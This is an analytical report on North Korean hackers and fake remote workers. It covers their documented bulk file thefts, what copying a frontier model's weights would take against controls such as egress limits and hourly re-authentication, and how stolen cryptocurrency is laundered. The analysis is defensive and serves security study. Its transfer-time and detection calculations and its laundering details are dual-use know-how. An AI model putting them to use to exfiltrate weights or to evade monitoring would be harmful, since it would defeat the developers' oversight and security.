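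Screen recording captures what a person can read at work. That could include some of an AI developer's most valuable knowledge, such as its training code or notes on a model's design, which a thief would need in order to use stolen weights. Screen recording is a poor way to copy the weights themselves, because nobody reads them on a screen.

Some workers steal data deliberately. Help Net Security reports that some took sensitive personal data from their employers and that a few tried to extort the people it belonged to. Others have threatened to leak company data after losing their jobs, and the FBI has recorded death threats against former managers and their families. The seven agencies describe one worker who published a company's source code in a dispute over pay. Most of these threats come at the end of a job, which suggests that workers often use stolen data to make money once their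 salary stops.

The published case closest to the AI industry is in a US Justice Department announcement of 30 June 2025, about a scheme that had placed workers in more than 100 American companies. One victim was an unnamed California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Between January and April 2024, an overseas member of the scheme used the contractor's laptop to get into files of technical data, some marked as subject to American arms export controls. In April 2026 a court sentenced two New Jersey men to nine and nearly eight years in prison for what appears to be the same scheme, since Help Net Security gives the same revenue of about $5 million.

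This is a documented case of a hired worker stealing data from a company that works on AI, which is more serious than wage fraud. The department described the stolen material as military technical data and did not mention model weights. It also didn't say how much data the worker took or whether the scheme's organisers chose the contractor for its technology. The worker may have found a remote job there and only later realised what data the laptop could access.

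In a second case announced that day, prosecutors accused four North Koreans of using remote jobs to steal more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency from their employers. The workers allegedly gained their employers' trust and then abused the access that came with their jobs, so they needed no malware or intrusion.

No published prosecution describes a North Korean worker inside a company that trains frontier models. This is weak evidence that none has worked at one, because prosecutors usually identify employers by industry rather than by name. The Ohio case, for example, involves employers in health care, communications, cyber support, retail and manufacturing. Amazon, which trains its own large models, has blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean job applications since April 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. The count indicates how often these workers apply, but few of Amazon's jobs involve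 AI models.

AI developers probably vet their staff more carefully than most of the employers in these cases, but the workers have adapted to vetting. The FBI says they pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, and give fingerprints or take drug tests for them. A background check on the helper may find nothing wrong, because the helper is a real person. Requiring staff to work in an office would defeat most of these schemes, since the person who turned up would have to do the job.

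A worker who got hired would already be inside the company, but his access to the weights would depend on his role. The seven agencies advise companies to limit contractors' access to source code and credentials and to consider the subcontractors further down the chain. If an AI developer followed this advice, a remote web programmer could not read the weights directly and would have to move laterally through its network like any other intruder. An engineer on the team that runs the models would be far more dangerous, but a worker with a borrowed identity would find that job much harder to get.

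## Case reports: North Korean thefts of large volumes of files

The heists described so far don't show whether North Korean hackers can copy terabytes out of a company, because stealing coins requires sending only a few short messages. Their spying is better evidence. A terabyte (TB) is 1,000 gigabytes (GB), and since 2021 they have allegedly taken over 3 TB from an American defence contractor, about 1 TB from South Korea's courts, and about 1.2 TB from dozens of South Korean companies. These figures come from police and prosecutors, not from the hackers' own claims, but they haven't been tested at trial.

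### South Korea's courts: a terabyte in two years

In 2024 South Korean police announced that malware had sent 1,014 GB of data out of a court computer network. TRT World's *North Korean hackers stole data from South Korea court computers* reports that the data went to eight servers, four in South Korea and four abroad, until antivirus software detected the malware. The Korea Daily's *North Korean hackers stole 1,014GB of data from South Korea* dates the copying to between 7 January 2021 and 9 February 2023. That is an average of 1.3 GB a day, about as much as half an hour of high-definition video, which a large organisation could easily miss in its network traffic.

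The true speed is less certain because the malware may have sent large batches on some days and nothing on others. The intruders also got in before January 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Recognizes Hacking Damage*, so some data may have left before the period that police measured.

Investigators could identify only 4.7 GB of the 1,014 GB that the hackers took. The identified files were 5,171 documents about people seeking debt relief, which police found outside the court's network. The court could not determine what else it had lost. The published accounts don't explain how police arrived at the total, but records of network traffic can show how much data left without showing what it contained.

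The intruders got in through flaws in the court's servers and virtual PCs (desktops that run on a central server). According to The Korea Daily's *A year later, top court finally admits North Korea may have hacked*, the court did not acknowledge the likely North Korean link until a year after the malware was discovered and three months after the press had reported it. NK News' *How North Korean cybercrime has laid bare vulnerabilities in ROK defenses* describes crackable passwords and late reporting as common problems among South Korean victims.

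### One group's American victims

The most detailed figures come from the American case against Rim Jong Hyok, who allegedly worked for North Korea's intelligence bureau as part of Andariel, the group that specialises in stealing defence secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) accuses him and his colleagues of extorting ransoms from American hospitals and using the money to pay for spying. It gives both the volume of data allegedly stolen and the period for five of the spying victims. Rim has not stood trial.

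The largest theft was from an unnamed defence contractor in Oregon. The hackers had access to its computers for over a month, starting around April 2022, and took more than 3 TB of compressed files. That is about 100 GB a day, or about nine megabits per second around the clock, which an ordinary home broadband line can carry. The files were unclassified and included limited technical information about maritime and uranium-processing projects.

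The hackers used the same malicious script and the same three rented servers against NASA. They had access there for more than three months but took only a little over 17 GB, so the Oregon theft was about 500 times as fast. The shared tools can't explain the difference. The NASA system was a web portal belonging to the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, and may have held less data. The Oregon company may also have had weaker monitoring, but the indictment does not describe its defences or how the theft was discovered.

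At two US Air Force bases, Randolph and Robins, the hackers used Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in late 2021 in widely used software. They had access to Randolph for over two weeks and to Robins for over ten days, until the flaw was fixed, and took about a gigabyte from each. They copied the Robins data on three separate occasions, so a daily average would hide a few short bursts of copying. It is unclear whether fixing the flaw prevented much further theft, because nobody has said how much more data those systems held.

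Long access did not always lead to a large theft. The hackers spent several months inside a Massachusetts contractor's network and took just over 30 GB, much of it technical information from 2010 or earlier. They had access to a Michigan contractor for seven months, but prosecutors mention no theft of files there. At a California satellite maker, they used the company's own administrator account for more than a month, but the indictment does not state a volume of stolen files.

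Malware copied the files to servers that the group had rented from a cloud company. From there, the hackers could send the files to North Korea when the victim could no longer interfere. The indictment does not establish that all 3 TB from Oregon reached Pyongyang.

NASA's investigators could see some of what the hackers were taking. According to NASA OIG's *NASA Cybercrime Sleuths Aid Nation-Wide Investigation to Expose North Korean Ransomware Scheme*, they went through thousands of snapshots of the hackers' commands and found a password that opened the encrypted file in which the hackers were collecting data. This makes the NASA volume one of the best-supported figures in the set, though the inspector general's office has an interest in presenting the case as a success. Its account describes a break-in "at NASA" without mentioning that the portal was the inspector general's own.

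### 1.2 terabytes from South Korean companies

In December 2023, Seoul police blamed the North Korean hacking group Andariel for stealing about 1.2 TB of data. *N. Korean hacker group Andariel steals S. Korean defense secrets* (Lee, 2023) describes the victims as dozens of defence companies. The Asia Business Daily's *North Korean hacking group 'Andariel' hacks domestic defense companies* also lists research institutes and financial, pharmaceutical and logistics companies. The stolen material included plans for laser anti-aircraft weapons and passwords to server accounts, which could help the hackers get into more systems.

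The group worked through a server that it rented from a South Korean company. Between December 2022 and March 2023, someone connected to it 83 times from a district of Pyongyang. If the hackers did all the copying in those months, they took about 10 GB a day across all their victims. But those are only the dates of the logins to the rented server, and some of the theft may have happened earlier.

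Yonhap, the South Korean news agency, counted about 250 stolen files, according to The Independent. They averaged nearly 5 GB each, far larger than an ordinary document or drawing, so the hackers had probably packed many documents into each file before sending it.

Most of the companies did not know about the theft until the police told them, and some that did know had kept quiet to protect their reputations. The Asia Business Daily calls the companies "virtually defenseless". The case is therefore good evidence that Andariel can collect a lot of data from many poorly defended companies, but very little evidence about whether it could steal from a well-defended one.

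In April 2023 the group moved more than 250 GB to another rented server, according to the American indictment. The data included weapons designs from a Taiwanese defence contractor and two South Korean ones. The 1.2 TB may include some of the same data, since the FBI and the Seoul police worked together on that case, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

A later police investigation is unusual because it counted attacks as well as thefts. KED Global reports that three North Korean groups attacked 83 South Korean defence contractors between October 2022 and July 2023 and took data from about ten, or roughly one in eight. None of the companies knew of the attacks before the police began investigating. However, the police could count only the attacks they traced, and The Record's *North Korean hacking group targeted weapons blueprints, nuclear facilities in cyber campaigns* reports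 that the hackers got into the networks of all 83 companies, which would make the figure a count of break-ins rather than all attempted attacks.

The police did not say how much data was stolen in these thefts, but one of the methods is relevant to bulk copying. From April to July 2023, Kimsuky, which mainly collects political intelligence, stole technical data through a flaw that let it download large files via a company's email system, The Record reported. The hackers evidently used a route the company had for sending large files out.

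### Cases measured in files or people

The most recent official figures give the number of files stolen rather than their total size. South Korea's intelligence service found that in 2025 North Korean hackers exploited three South Korean document management products. The Korea Herald's *N. Korea's crypto theft hits record W2tr* reports that the hackers created administrator accounts and stole between 700 and 2.6 million files per product. If the files averaged 100 kilobytes, 2.6 million of them would total 260 GB; if they averaged a megabyte, the total would be 2.6 TB. The service has not published an average file size, so outsiders cannot tell whether this was one of the largest thefts on record or a medium-sized one.

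Andariel also broke into important infrastructure in 2025 through a company that maintained its IT systems. The group took control of more than 20 servers and stole blueprints. As in the DMM Bitcoin theft, the hackers started with a supplier, but here they aimed to copy files.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of South Korean hospital network* (2023) and *Targeting of specialized engineering companies* (2022) describe two older thefts without giving the volume of data stolen. Kimsuky took the personal data of over 800,000 patients and staff from Seoul National University Hospital in 2021. Personal records are small, so even this many may amount to only a few gigabytes. Hackers using tools and methods associated with the Lazarus name broke into one computer at an engineering company, reached 18 more, and stole the company's designs and other sensitive data. NK News also mentions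 the theft of war plans from South Korea's defence ministry without giving a volume.

### Five terabytes taken from the hackers

Vangelis Stykas, chief technology officer of the American security firm Kumio, copied 5 TB of hacking records from one North Korean group's servers over 22 months, according to Herald Economy's *미국 보안업체에 뚫린 북한 해킹조직…1천640개 기업 공격 사실 확인* (2026), which relays a report in Wired. This is the largest figure in any of these cases, but it measures data taken from North Koreans. Stykas did not say in detail how he got in, but some of the hackers had infected their own computers with malware.

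Stykas found records of intrusions at 1,640 companies in 57 countries. At 700 to 800 of them, the hackers had obtained something serious, such as full administrator control or cryptocurrency keys. They mostly got in through fake job interviews, as WaterPlum does. Some of the infected contractors had access to as many as 30 companies. The victims he named include the exchange Coinbase and the phone maker Oppo. Several organisations changed passwords or ended contracts after he contacted them, but others denied the breach or said there was no evidence linking it to North Korea.

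The 5 TB that Stykas took probably includes the hackers' chats and working files as well as stolen data, so it doesn't show how much the group stole from its victims. Working alone and averaging about 7.5 GB a day, he copied more data from professional hackers than any North Korean group is known to have taken from a single victim. Copying terabytes slowly from people who aren't watching their own network is therefore not a rare skill.

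### Volumes and rates

| Victim | Volume copied | Period | Average per day | How the data left | Who noticed | Known defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean courts | 1,014 GB, of which 4.7 GB identified | January 2021 to February 2023 | 1.3 GB | To eight servers, four of them abroad | Antivirus software, after two years | Flaws in servers and virtual PCs |
| NASA inspector general's portal | Over 17 GB | Over three months from February 2022 | 0.2 GB | In an encrypted file, to a rented server | NASA's investigators, who began work in early 2022 | Log4Shell flaw, according to NASA OIG |
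| Randolph Air Force Base | Nearly 1 GB | Over two weeks, around April 2022 | Under 0.1 GB | To a rented server | Not stated | Known flaw unrepaired for months |
| Robins Air Force Base | Over 1 GB | Over ten days, around April 2022 | 0.1 GB | In three batches, to a rented server | Not stated | Known flaw unrepaired for months |
| Oregon defence contractor | Over 3 TB, compressed | Over a month from around April 2022 | 100 GB | To rented servers | Not stated | Not stated |
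| Massachusetts defence contractor | Over 30 GB | Several months from November 2022 | 0.3 GB, if "several" means three | To a rented server | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dozens of South Korean companies | 1.2 TB in total | Log-ins from December 2022 to March 2023 | Up to 10 GB, across all victims | Through a rented South Korean server | Police; most companies were unaware | "Virtually defenseless" |

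The averages for the American victims are rough, because prosecutors gave only minimum volumes and minimum periods.

North Korean hackers have probably taken a terabyte or more from a single organisation at least twice. The theft from the courts took about two years. Only the Oregon case suggests that they can take that much in weeks, and the evidence for that speed is a single paragraph of an indictment. A trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight would take about ten days to copy at the Oregon rate and just over two years at the courts' rate.

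The victims' defences were mostly poor. The US Justice Department's press release, *North Korean Government Hacker Charged for Involvement in Ransomware Attacks*, attributes Andariel's break-ins to known flaws that the victims had not fixed. None of the published accounts mentions a limit on outgoing data at any victim, so we can't tell from these cases whether these hackers could get past one. The table also leaves out any thefts that a good limit stopped and any that nobody has discovered.

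Half of a model's weights would also be much less useful to a thief than half of a contractor's files. A thief who loses access halfway through copying the files may already have the drawings he wanted. The Oregon theft shows that the hackers could move 3 TB, but not that they could have finished copying a particular 3 TB file.

### Whether the coin thieves also stole the files

Andariel accounts for six of the seven rows in the table. The largest coin thefts are blamed on a different group, TraderTraitor, which belongs to the same intelligence agency. CISA's *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign* places Andariel in the agency's 3rd Bureau. Andariel also steals money, but mainly to cover its own costs. An FBI official told reporters that its ransom income and its spying support each other, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Sekoia divides the old Lazarus umbrella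 into six clusters, nearly all of which earn money, some of them to fund their own spying.

The units don't seem to pool their income. On 23 March 2022 North Korean hackers took about $625 million from Ronin. On or about the next day, Andariel's hackers locked a Colorado clinic's computers and demanded three bitcoin. They later used some of the ransom to pay for rented servers. A unit with a share of the Ronin money would hardly have needed the ransom. But the regime may have kept the Ronin money for its weapons programmes and still let the two units share people or tools.

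It is harder to tell whether the hackers behind the court theft also steal cryptocurrency, because investigators blamed Lazarus, which is an umbrella name. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Computer Network Breached by North Korean Hackers*, they based this on Lazarus's LazarDoor malware, servers paid for in cryptocurrency, and internet addresses from earlier cases. The same problem affects the thefts from defence contractors, for which The Korea Daily's *North Korean hackers have stolen technical data* lists Lazarus alongside Andariel and Kimsuky.

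The group that Stykas studied comes closest to combining the two kinds of theft, since it steals both cryptocurrency and confidential information. There is good evidence that it has access to hundreds of companies, but no public evidence that it has copied a terabyte from any one of them. No one has publicly tied TraderTraitor to a bulk theft of files either.

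## Measurements and calculation: what it takes to move a weight file out of a defended developer

The Oregon contractor allegedly lost more than 3 TB in about a month, but prosecutors did not say whether it limited how much data could leave its network. Anthropic says it has such limits. The time thieves would need to steal a model from such a company depends mainly on the size of the weights and how fast they could send them out.

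### File size and transfer time

A model's weights are also called its parameters. The size of the file that holds them is:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The French company Mistral (2025) reports that Mistral Large 3, a model whose weights anyone may download, has 675 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, a page for developers, lists the model in FP8, a number format that takes one byte per parameter, so the weights come to about 675 GB. The model uses only 41 billion parameters at a time, but which ones it uses depends on the text, so a thief who wanted the whole model would need all 675 billion.

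Network speeds are in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying Mistral Large 3 would take 5,400 seconds, or an hour and a half. The other columns of the table show a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one or two bytes per parameter.

| Rate of copying | 675 GB | 1 TB | 2 TB |
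|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 1.5 hours | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 15 hours | 22 hours | 44 hours |
| 100 GB a day, roughly the alleged Oregon rate | 7 days | 10 days | 20 days |
| 10 GB a day | 68 days | 100 days | 200 days |

A thief would do slightly worse than the first two rows show, because other traffic shares the connection. But many data centres have connections much faster than a gigabit per second, so a large developer can't count on a slow network to protect its weights. The last row shows what a deliberate limit might achieve.

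The developers of the leading closed models do not publish the size of their weight files. RAND based its assumption that the leading models take up terabytes on an outsider's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, given in a podcast interview. The times in the table are proportional to file size, so a 10 TB model would take nearly three years to copy at 10 GB a day.

### How a limit raises the chance of detection

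An egress limit suits AI models because their answers are tiny compared with their weights. Suppose, for illustration, that a server running a 1 TB model writes 10,000 tokens a second around the clock for all its users combined. At about four bytes per token, the answers total about 3.5 GB a day. A limit of 10 GB a day would leave room for them, but sending out 1 TB, the size of the weights, would take 100 days.

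A limit on outbound data gives defenders many more days to notice the theft. Without one, a thief with a fast connection could finish in a couple of hours, perhaps before staff had worked out what an alert meant.

If the chance of detection is the same every day and each day is independent of the others, then:

P(detected) = 1 − (1 − p)^d

Here p is the chance of detection on any one day and d is the number of days that the copying takes.

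| Daily chance of detection | 1 day of copying | 10 days | 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 5 per cent | 40 per cent | 99 per cent |

Slowing a theft down helps much less at a company that rarely checks its outgoing traffic. Hackers copied data from South Korea's courts for 763 days before antivirus software detected them. If they had a 50 per cent chance of going undetected that long, the daily chance of detection was about 0.09 per cent. At that rate, a 100-day theft would go unnoticed about nine times out of ten.

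In practice, the chances of detection on different days are not independent. A monitoring tool that fails to recognise the traffic on the first day will probably fail on the second too, so the formula may overstate the defender's chance of detecting the theft. But the thieves need their stolen login and malware to keep working throughout, and ordinary maintenance can cut them off by accident. At Robins Air Force Base, Andariel lost access when somebody fixed the flaw that had let the hackers in.

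A model can also become outdated during a slow theft. Mistral released Large 3 on 2 December 2025 and retired it in favour of Large 4 on 31 October 2026, about 11 months later. Copying Large 3 at 10 GB a day would have taken a fifth of that time. An old model could still be useful to a state that has nothing as good, but it would be worth less than the thieves expected.

A developer cannot apply such a limit to every transfer, because it has to send out full copies whenever it starts running a model in a new data centre. Its rules about who may approve those transfers matter as much as the limit.

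### The controls that Anthropic has published

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 that covers events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An appendix lists ten controls that protect the company's weights. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog post, summarises them. The table below groups the controls by the step of a theft each would mainly hinder.

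| Step | Controls |
|---|---|
| Getting in | Only approved programs may run; staff log in with physical security keys; only authorised devices may connect |
| Reaching the weights | Two people must approve access to weights; accounts with wide powers in the cloud must log in again every hour; the network is divided into separate parts; systems refuse privileged commands from unapproved locations |
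| Getting the weights out | Limits on outgoing bandwidth; restrictions on cloud storage locations |
| All steps | Central monitoring that looks for unusual activity |

Several of these controls work better together. Someone who copied 1 TB over 100 days through one of the powerful cloud accounts would have to pass about 2,400 hourly logins, but only two or three if they copied it at a gigabit per second. Safe, the wallet company that the Bybit thieves broke into, asked its staff to repeat the login check only every 12 hours.

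The appendix also contains caveats about six of the ten controls, but Anthropic has redacted them and does not say which six. The redaction is reasonable, since publishing the weaknesses would help thieves, but outsiders cannot tell whether the bandwidth limit is one of the six. ai.rud.is gives no figure for the limit either. The figure matters because a limit of 10 GB a day would delay a thief ten times as long as one of 100 GB.

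Anthropic calls this set of protections ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3, and aims it mainly at criminals and corporate spies, as it did in its 2025 policy. The August report excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who can combine several software flaws that nobody else knows about. The 2025 wording excluded TraderTraitor, but it is less clear that the August wording does, because published accounts of the group's thefts describe deceived employees and stolen logins rather than combinations of such flaws.

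According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says that neither it nor any other frontier developer can yet stop the attackers its security standard excludes. Its admission about itself is credible because it is embarrassing, but its claim about rivals is weaker because it cannot inspect their systems and the claim makes its own shortfall look normal. The standard is also fairly new. Anthropic said in its report on the protections that it was introducing them before it knew whether they were necessary, partly to start improving them sooner.

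Weights are harder to defend when more places hold them. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists models that run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as on Anthropic's own service, and versions for American government users on Amazon's secret and top secret clouds. Servers need a model's weights to run it, so each of these places probably holds copies. In August the company warned that the number of places to attack keeps growing as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

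Outsiders have publicly checked little of this. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of the risk report, but it had not done so when the blogger thezvi wrote about the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The incident tested part of the system and apparently prompted Recorded Future's warning about North Korea.

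Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The account gives no sign that the contractors tried to reach the weights, so the incident is weak evidence about what would happen to someone who did.

### RAND's study of weight security

RAND's 2024 study is the usual benchmark for controls like these. It draws on academic papers, security reports, government documents and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen of the experts held senior jobs at frontier AI companies, which the study was about, and eight of those 14 worked in security. The other 18 were government and industry security specialists, independent AI experts and insider-threat specialists.

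RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. It lists 38 routes to the weights in nine categories, including wiretaps and physical break-ins. The list covers routes with evidence of use in a real attack, new routes that most of the experts who commented thought likely to work, and a few advanced routes that several experts said states had used in secret.

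Next, RAND asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. It showed them draft scores, collected objections and held workshops where they could argue in person. The final scores are rough averages. Experts agreed less about states, the attackers that matter most here, than about criminals.

These scores apply to an average technology company with basic security. A route counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. A high score for social engineering therefore means that tricking staff usually helps a thief make progress, as it did in the Binance and Bybit thefts. It doesn't measure how often a thief would get the whole file out of a company with Anthropic's controls.

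RAND's main finding was that the 38 routes vary so much that strong protection against one category does little against the others. An egress limit alone is therefore not enough. Eight of the routes were probably feasible for states but out of reach for amateurs, criminals and insiders. An attacker without a state's resources could use up to 30 routes, which include most of North Korea's known methods.

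The RAND study defines five security levels by the attackers each can probably stop: amateurs at SL1, opportunistic professionals at SL2, criminal syndicates and insiders at SL3, the standard operations of leading state hackers at SL4, and the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. It lists measures for each level. At SL3, RAND expects developers to keep weights on dedicated machines, let staff use them only through software that makes copying hard, and require several people to authorise sensitive access.

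RAND calls for hardware-enforced output limits only at SL4, where it also recommends isolated storage for the weights and a delay that gives reviewers time to check requests. Anthropic has a bandwidth limit in a programme aimed mainly at criminals, which is ahead of RAND's schedule in one respect. But it is unclear from ai.rud.is whether hardware or software enforces that limit, and an intruder with administrator privileges would find a hardware limit much harder to change.

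RAND also warned that it might be underestimating the threat, partly because states develop methods that others discover only years later.

### Where the developers stand now

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately replied to it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Daily Sabah does not identify the assessors, so it is hard to judge how independent they were. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) instead puts both companies below level 3.

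Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies' security, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached level 3. She thought both were far from able to stop a state as capable as China, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. She now leads research at a policy institute and wants the federal government to be more involved in protecting the companies, which gives her a reason to stress their weaknesses. But Anthropic's own account supports her, because level 3 is supposed to stop insiders and Anthropic says its protections do not cover sophisticated ones. The reported ratings do not cover Google DeepMind.

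The difference between "at" and "just below" level 3 may matter more for North Korea than for China. RAND's third class of attacker includes many famous criminal hacking groups, and its fourth includes many of the leading state-sponsored ones. TraderTraitor fits both descriptions. If it belongs in the third class, a company that fully met level 3 could probably stop it, but one just below it might not. If it belongs in the fourth, neither company's reported level would be enough to stop it.

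World Journal reports that moving up a security level would require systems cut off from outside networks, tight control of suppliers around the world and fewer staff with access, all of which slow down work on improving models. RAND noted that customers also expect to reach a model online at any time, which limits how far a developer can isolate it. A developer has to keep its best model connected if it wants to sell access to it, whereas an exchange can keep most of its coins offline.

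North Korea has also become much richer since RAND's study, which cites an old estimate, from a defector, that the country's military spent roughly $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. The thieves quickly moved $2.4 billion of the Binance haul beyond any issuer's reach, three to six times that estimate. Much of the money presumably goes to weapons, but a lack of funds is unlikely to keep North Korean hackers away from AI developers.

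Other ways to copy a model's abilities are getting harder, which may make the weights more attractive. One of these ways is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

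RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes, but distillation produces an imitation of the model rather than a copy of its weights. It requires only a large number of the model's answers, so a limit designed to keep terabytes from leaving would do little to prevent it. Anthropic expects that developers' efforts to block distillation and check customers' identities will make stealing the weights comparatively more worthwhile. This is plausible, but the company offers no example of a thief who switched from one to the other.

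### No confirmed theft of a closed model's weights

As of early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. The International AI Safety Report found no such case, but it covered only the period up to December 2025. Since then, Anthropic has said that the contractors who used its models in April took no weights, and OpenAI did not mention weights in its account of the poisoned Axios package. Both statements come from the companies themselves. The Financial Times report is about how well the two companies could resist a theft and does not claim that one has happened.

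Jacob Coxon, who was a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He argued that the companies recruit quickly around the world and vet people less thoroughly than defence contractors do.

Coxon has worked at both companies, so he is well placed to describe their vetting. However, NDTV reports no evidence that he knows of a particular spy, and he warned only that insiders could steal a model. His claim also concerns China rather than North Korea. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk, which makes his claim more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

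## What happens after the theft: laundering coins, and running or selling a model

North Korea can't buy much directly with stolen cryptocurrency, so its hackers and their partners have to exchange the coins for money or goods before investigators can freeze or recover them. Nobody could freeze or take back a stolen copy of a model's weights, but the copy would bring in nothing until the thief ran it, sold it or used it for extortion.

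### Racing the issuers

About 54 per cent of the Binance haul was in stablecoins, which a company issues at a fixed value, usually one dollar, and can freeze. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could freeze them. The Daily Hodl (2025) reported Elliptic's finding that North Korean hackers typically begin by swapping stolen tokens for coins without an issuer.

The Binance thieves accepted heavy losses to do this quickly. According to The Block, they swapped $325 million of stablecoins for $285 million of ether in nearly 20 minutes, a loss of 12 per cent, with some trades as much as 26 per cent below market prices. They also pledged $59.9 million in stablecoins to Aave, an automated lending service, and borrowed 19,762 ether, worth about $43 million at the post-theft price. They had little reason to repay the loan, since they could keep the ether and leave the lender with coins that an issuer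 might freeze.

Elliptic estimates that the thieves swapped about $786 million of stablecoins before the issuers froze the rest, according to Voice of America's *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти*. If 54 per cent of Elliptic's $6.43 billion total was stablecoins, that left about $2.7 billion to freeze, almost exactly the amount TRM Labs counted as frozen on 30 October. So the issuers seem to have frozen nearly all the stablecoins that the thieves had not already swapped.

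They did most of this within a day. *It's always North Korea* (White, 2026) put the frozen sum at about $2.4 billion on the day after the theft, and that sum has grown slowly since.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Frozen, seized or returned | Still in wallets linked to the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October | TRM Labs | Nearly $2.7 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 9 November | Elliptic | $2.85 billion | About $3 billion |
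| 20 November | Elliptic | $2.85 billion | About $2.35 billion |
| 23 November | U.S. Department of Justice | Over $2.9 billion | Not given |

TRM and Elliptic probably count differently, so the rise from $2.4 billion to $3 billion doesn't mean the thieves got anything back. Elliptic's two figures are easier to compare, and they suggest that about $650 million left the linked wallets in 11 days.

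Elliptic puts the frozen share at 44 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent after the Bybit theft. The difference reflects the kind of coins stolen more than any improvement in policing, because the Bybit thieves took mainly ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. Coins without an issuer can still sometimes be frozen. TRM credits part of the Binance freeze to the Arbitrum Security Council, a committee with emergency powers over a network built on top of Ethereum.

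Binance doesn't automatically get frozen coins back. On 23 November the American government asked a court to order the forfeiture of over $1.1 billion (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026). Four days earlier, an Abu Dhabi court had issued a $6.5 billion worldwide freezing order listing about 26,000 wallets (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi court grants Binance $6.5-billion freezing order to recover stolen assets*, 2026). The order helps exchanges and issuers block coins that reach them, but UA.News notes that it can't stop transfers from wallets the thieves control.

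### From the wallets to a broker

The launderers then spread the coins across more than 20,000 wallets on 16 blockchains, making over 65,000 transactions by 9 November, about one every ten seconds. Elliptic thinks the evidence points to ordinary automation software, though the speed led some people to suspect AI.

They had also swapped about 150 million XRP, nearly two-thirds of what they took, mostly for bitcoin. More than $600 million of the haul passed through THORChain, a service that swaps coins between blockchains, although some of it may have gone through more than once. The FBI asked THORChain's operators to block the thieves' addresses. THORChain states on its website that it does not censor transactions, and TRM estimates that it earned up to $1 million in fees from the laundering, according to *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026),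 a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

Another tool is the coinjoin, which merges several people's bitcoin payments into one transaction so that outsiders can't tell whose coins went where. Elliptic had traced about $10 million of the stolen funds through coinjoins by 9 November and $342 million by 26 November.

To get cash, the launderers still need an exchange or an over-the-counter broker, a dealer who trades directly with customers. According to TRM, as reported in Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025’s $2.7bn Crypto Theft*, professional launderers buy hacked coins at a discount and pay in yuan, in goods or through front companies. After the Bybit theft, the thieves took ten days to launder 499,000 ether but several months to turn it into ordinary money.

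In November, Elliptic saw little sign that anyone had cashed out the Binance coins. But a launderer can hand a broker the private key to a wallet, which changes who controls the coins without a transaction on the ledger. BeInCrypto reports that Chainalysis acknowledges this limitation.

The process is slow, but it does not need to work well. The coins stolen from Binance were worth about a sixth of North Korea's estimated annual output, and Ari Redbord of TRM told Reuters that cashing out even a fraction of them would be a windfall.

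### A file with no market

These laundering skills would not help someone with a stolen weight file. No public ledger records where a copied file goes, so the thief would not need thousands of wallets to hide its trail. A court could order people to delete their copies, but it would first have to find those copies.

A thief would have trouble finding a buyer for stolen weights. Brokers buy stolen ether at a discount because they can resell it at a public market price. Weights have no such price, and few buyers have the hardware to use them. A buyer would also want proof that the file was genuine. The seller could demonstrate the model by running it, but handing over the file for testing would give the product away. Each buyer could also resell the weights or publish them, and once they were published nobody would pay for them.

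Another government would be the most plausible customer for a stolen model, and it might pay in fuel, food or weapons technology instead of money. This is speculation, since nobody has shown that Pyongyang has such a customer.

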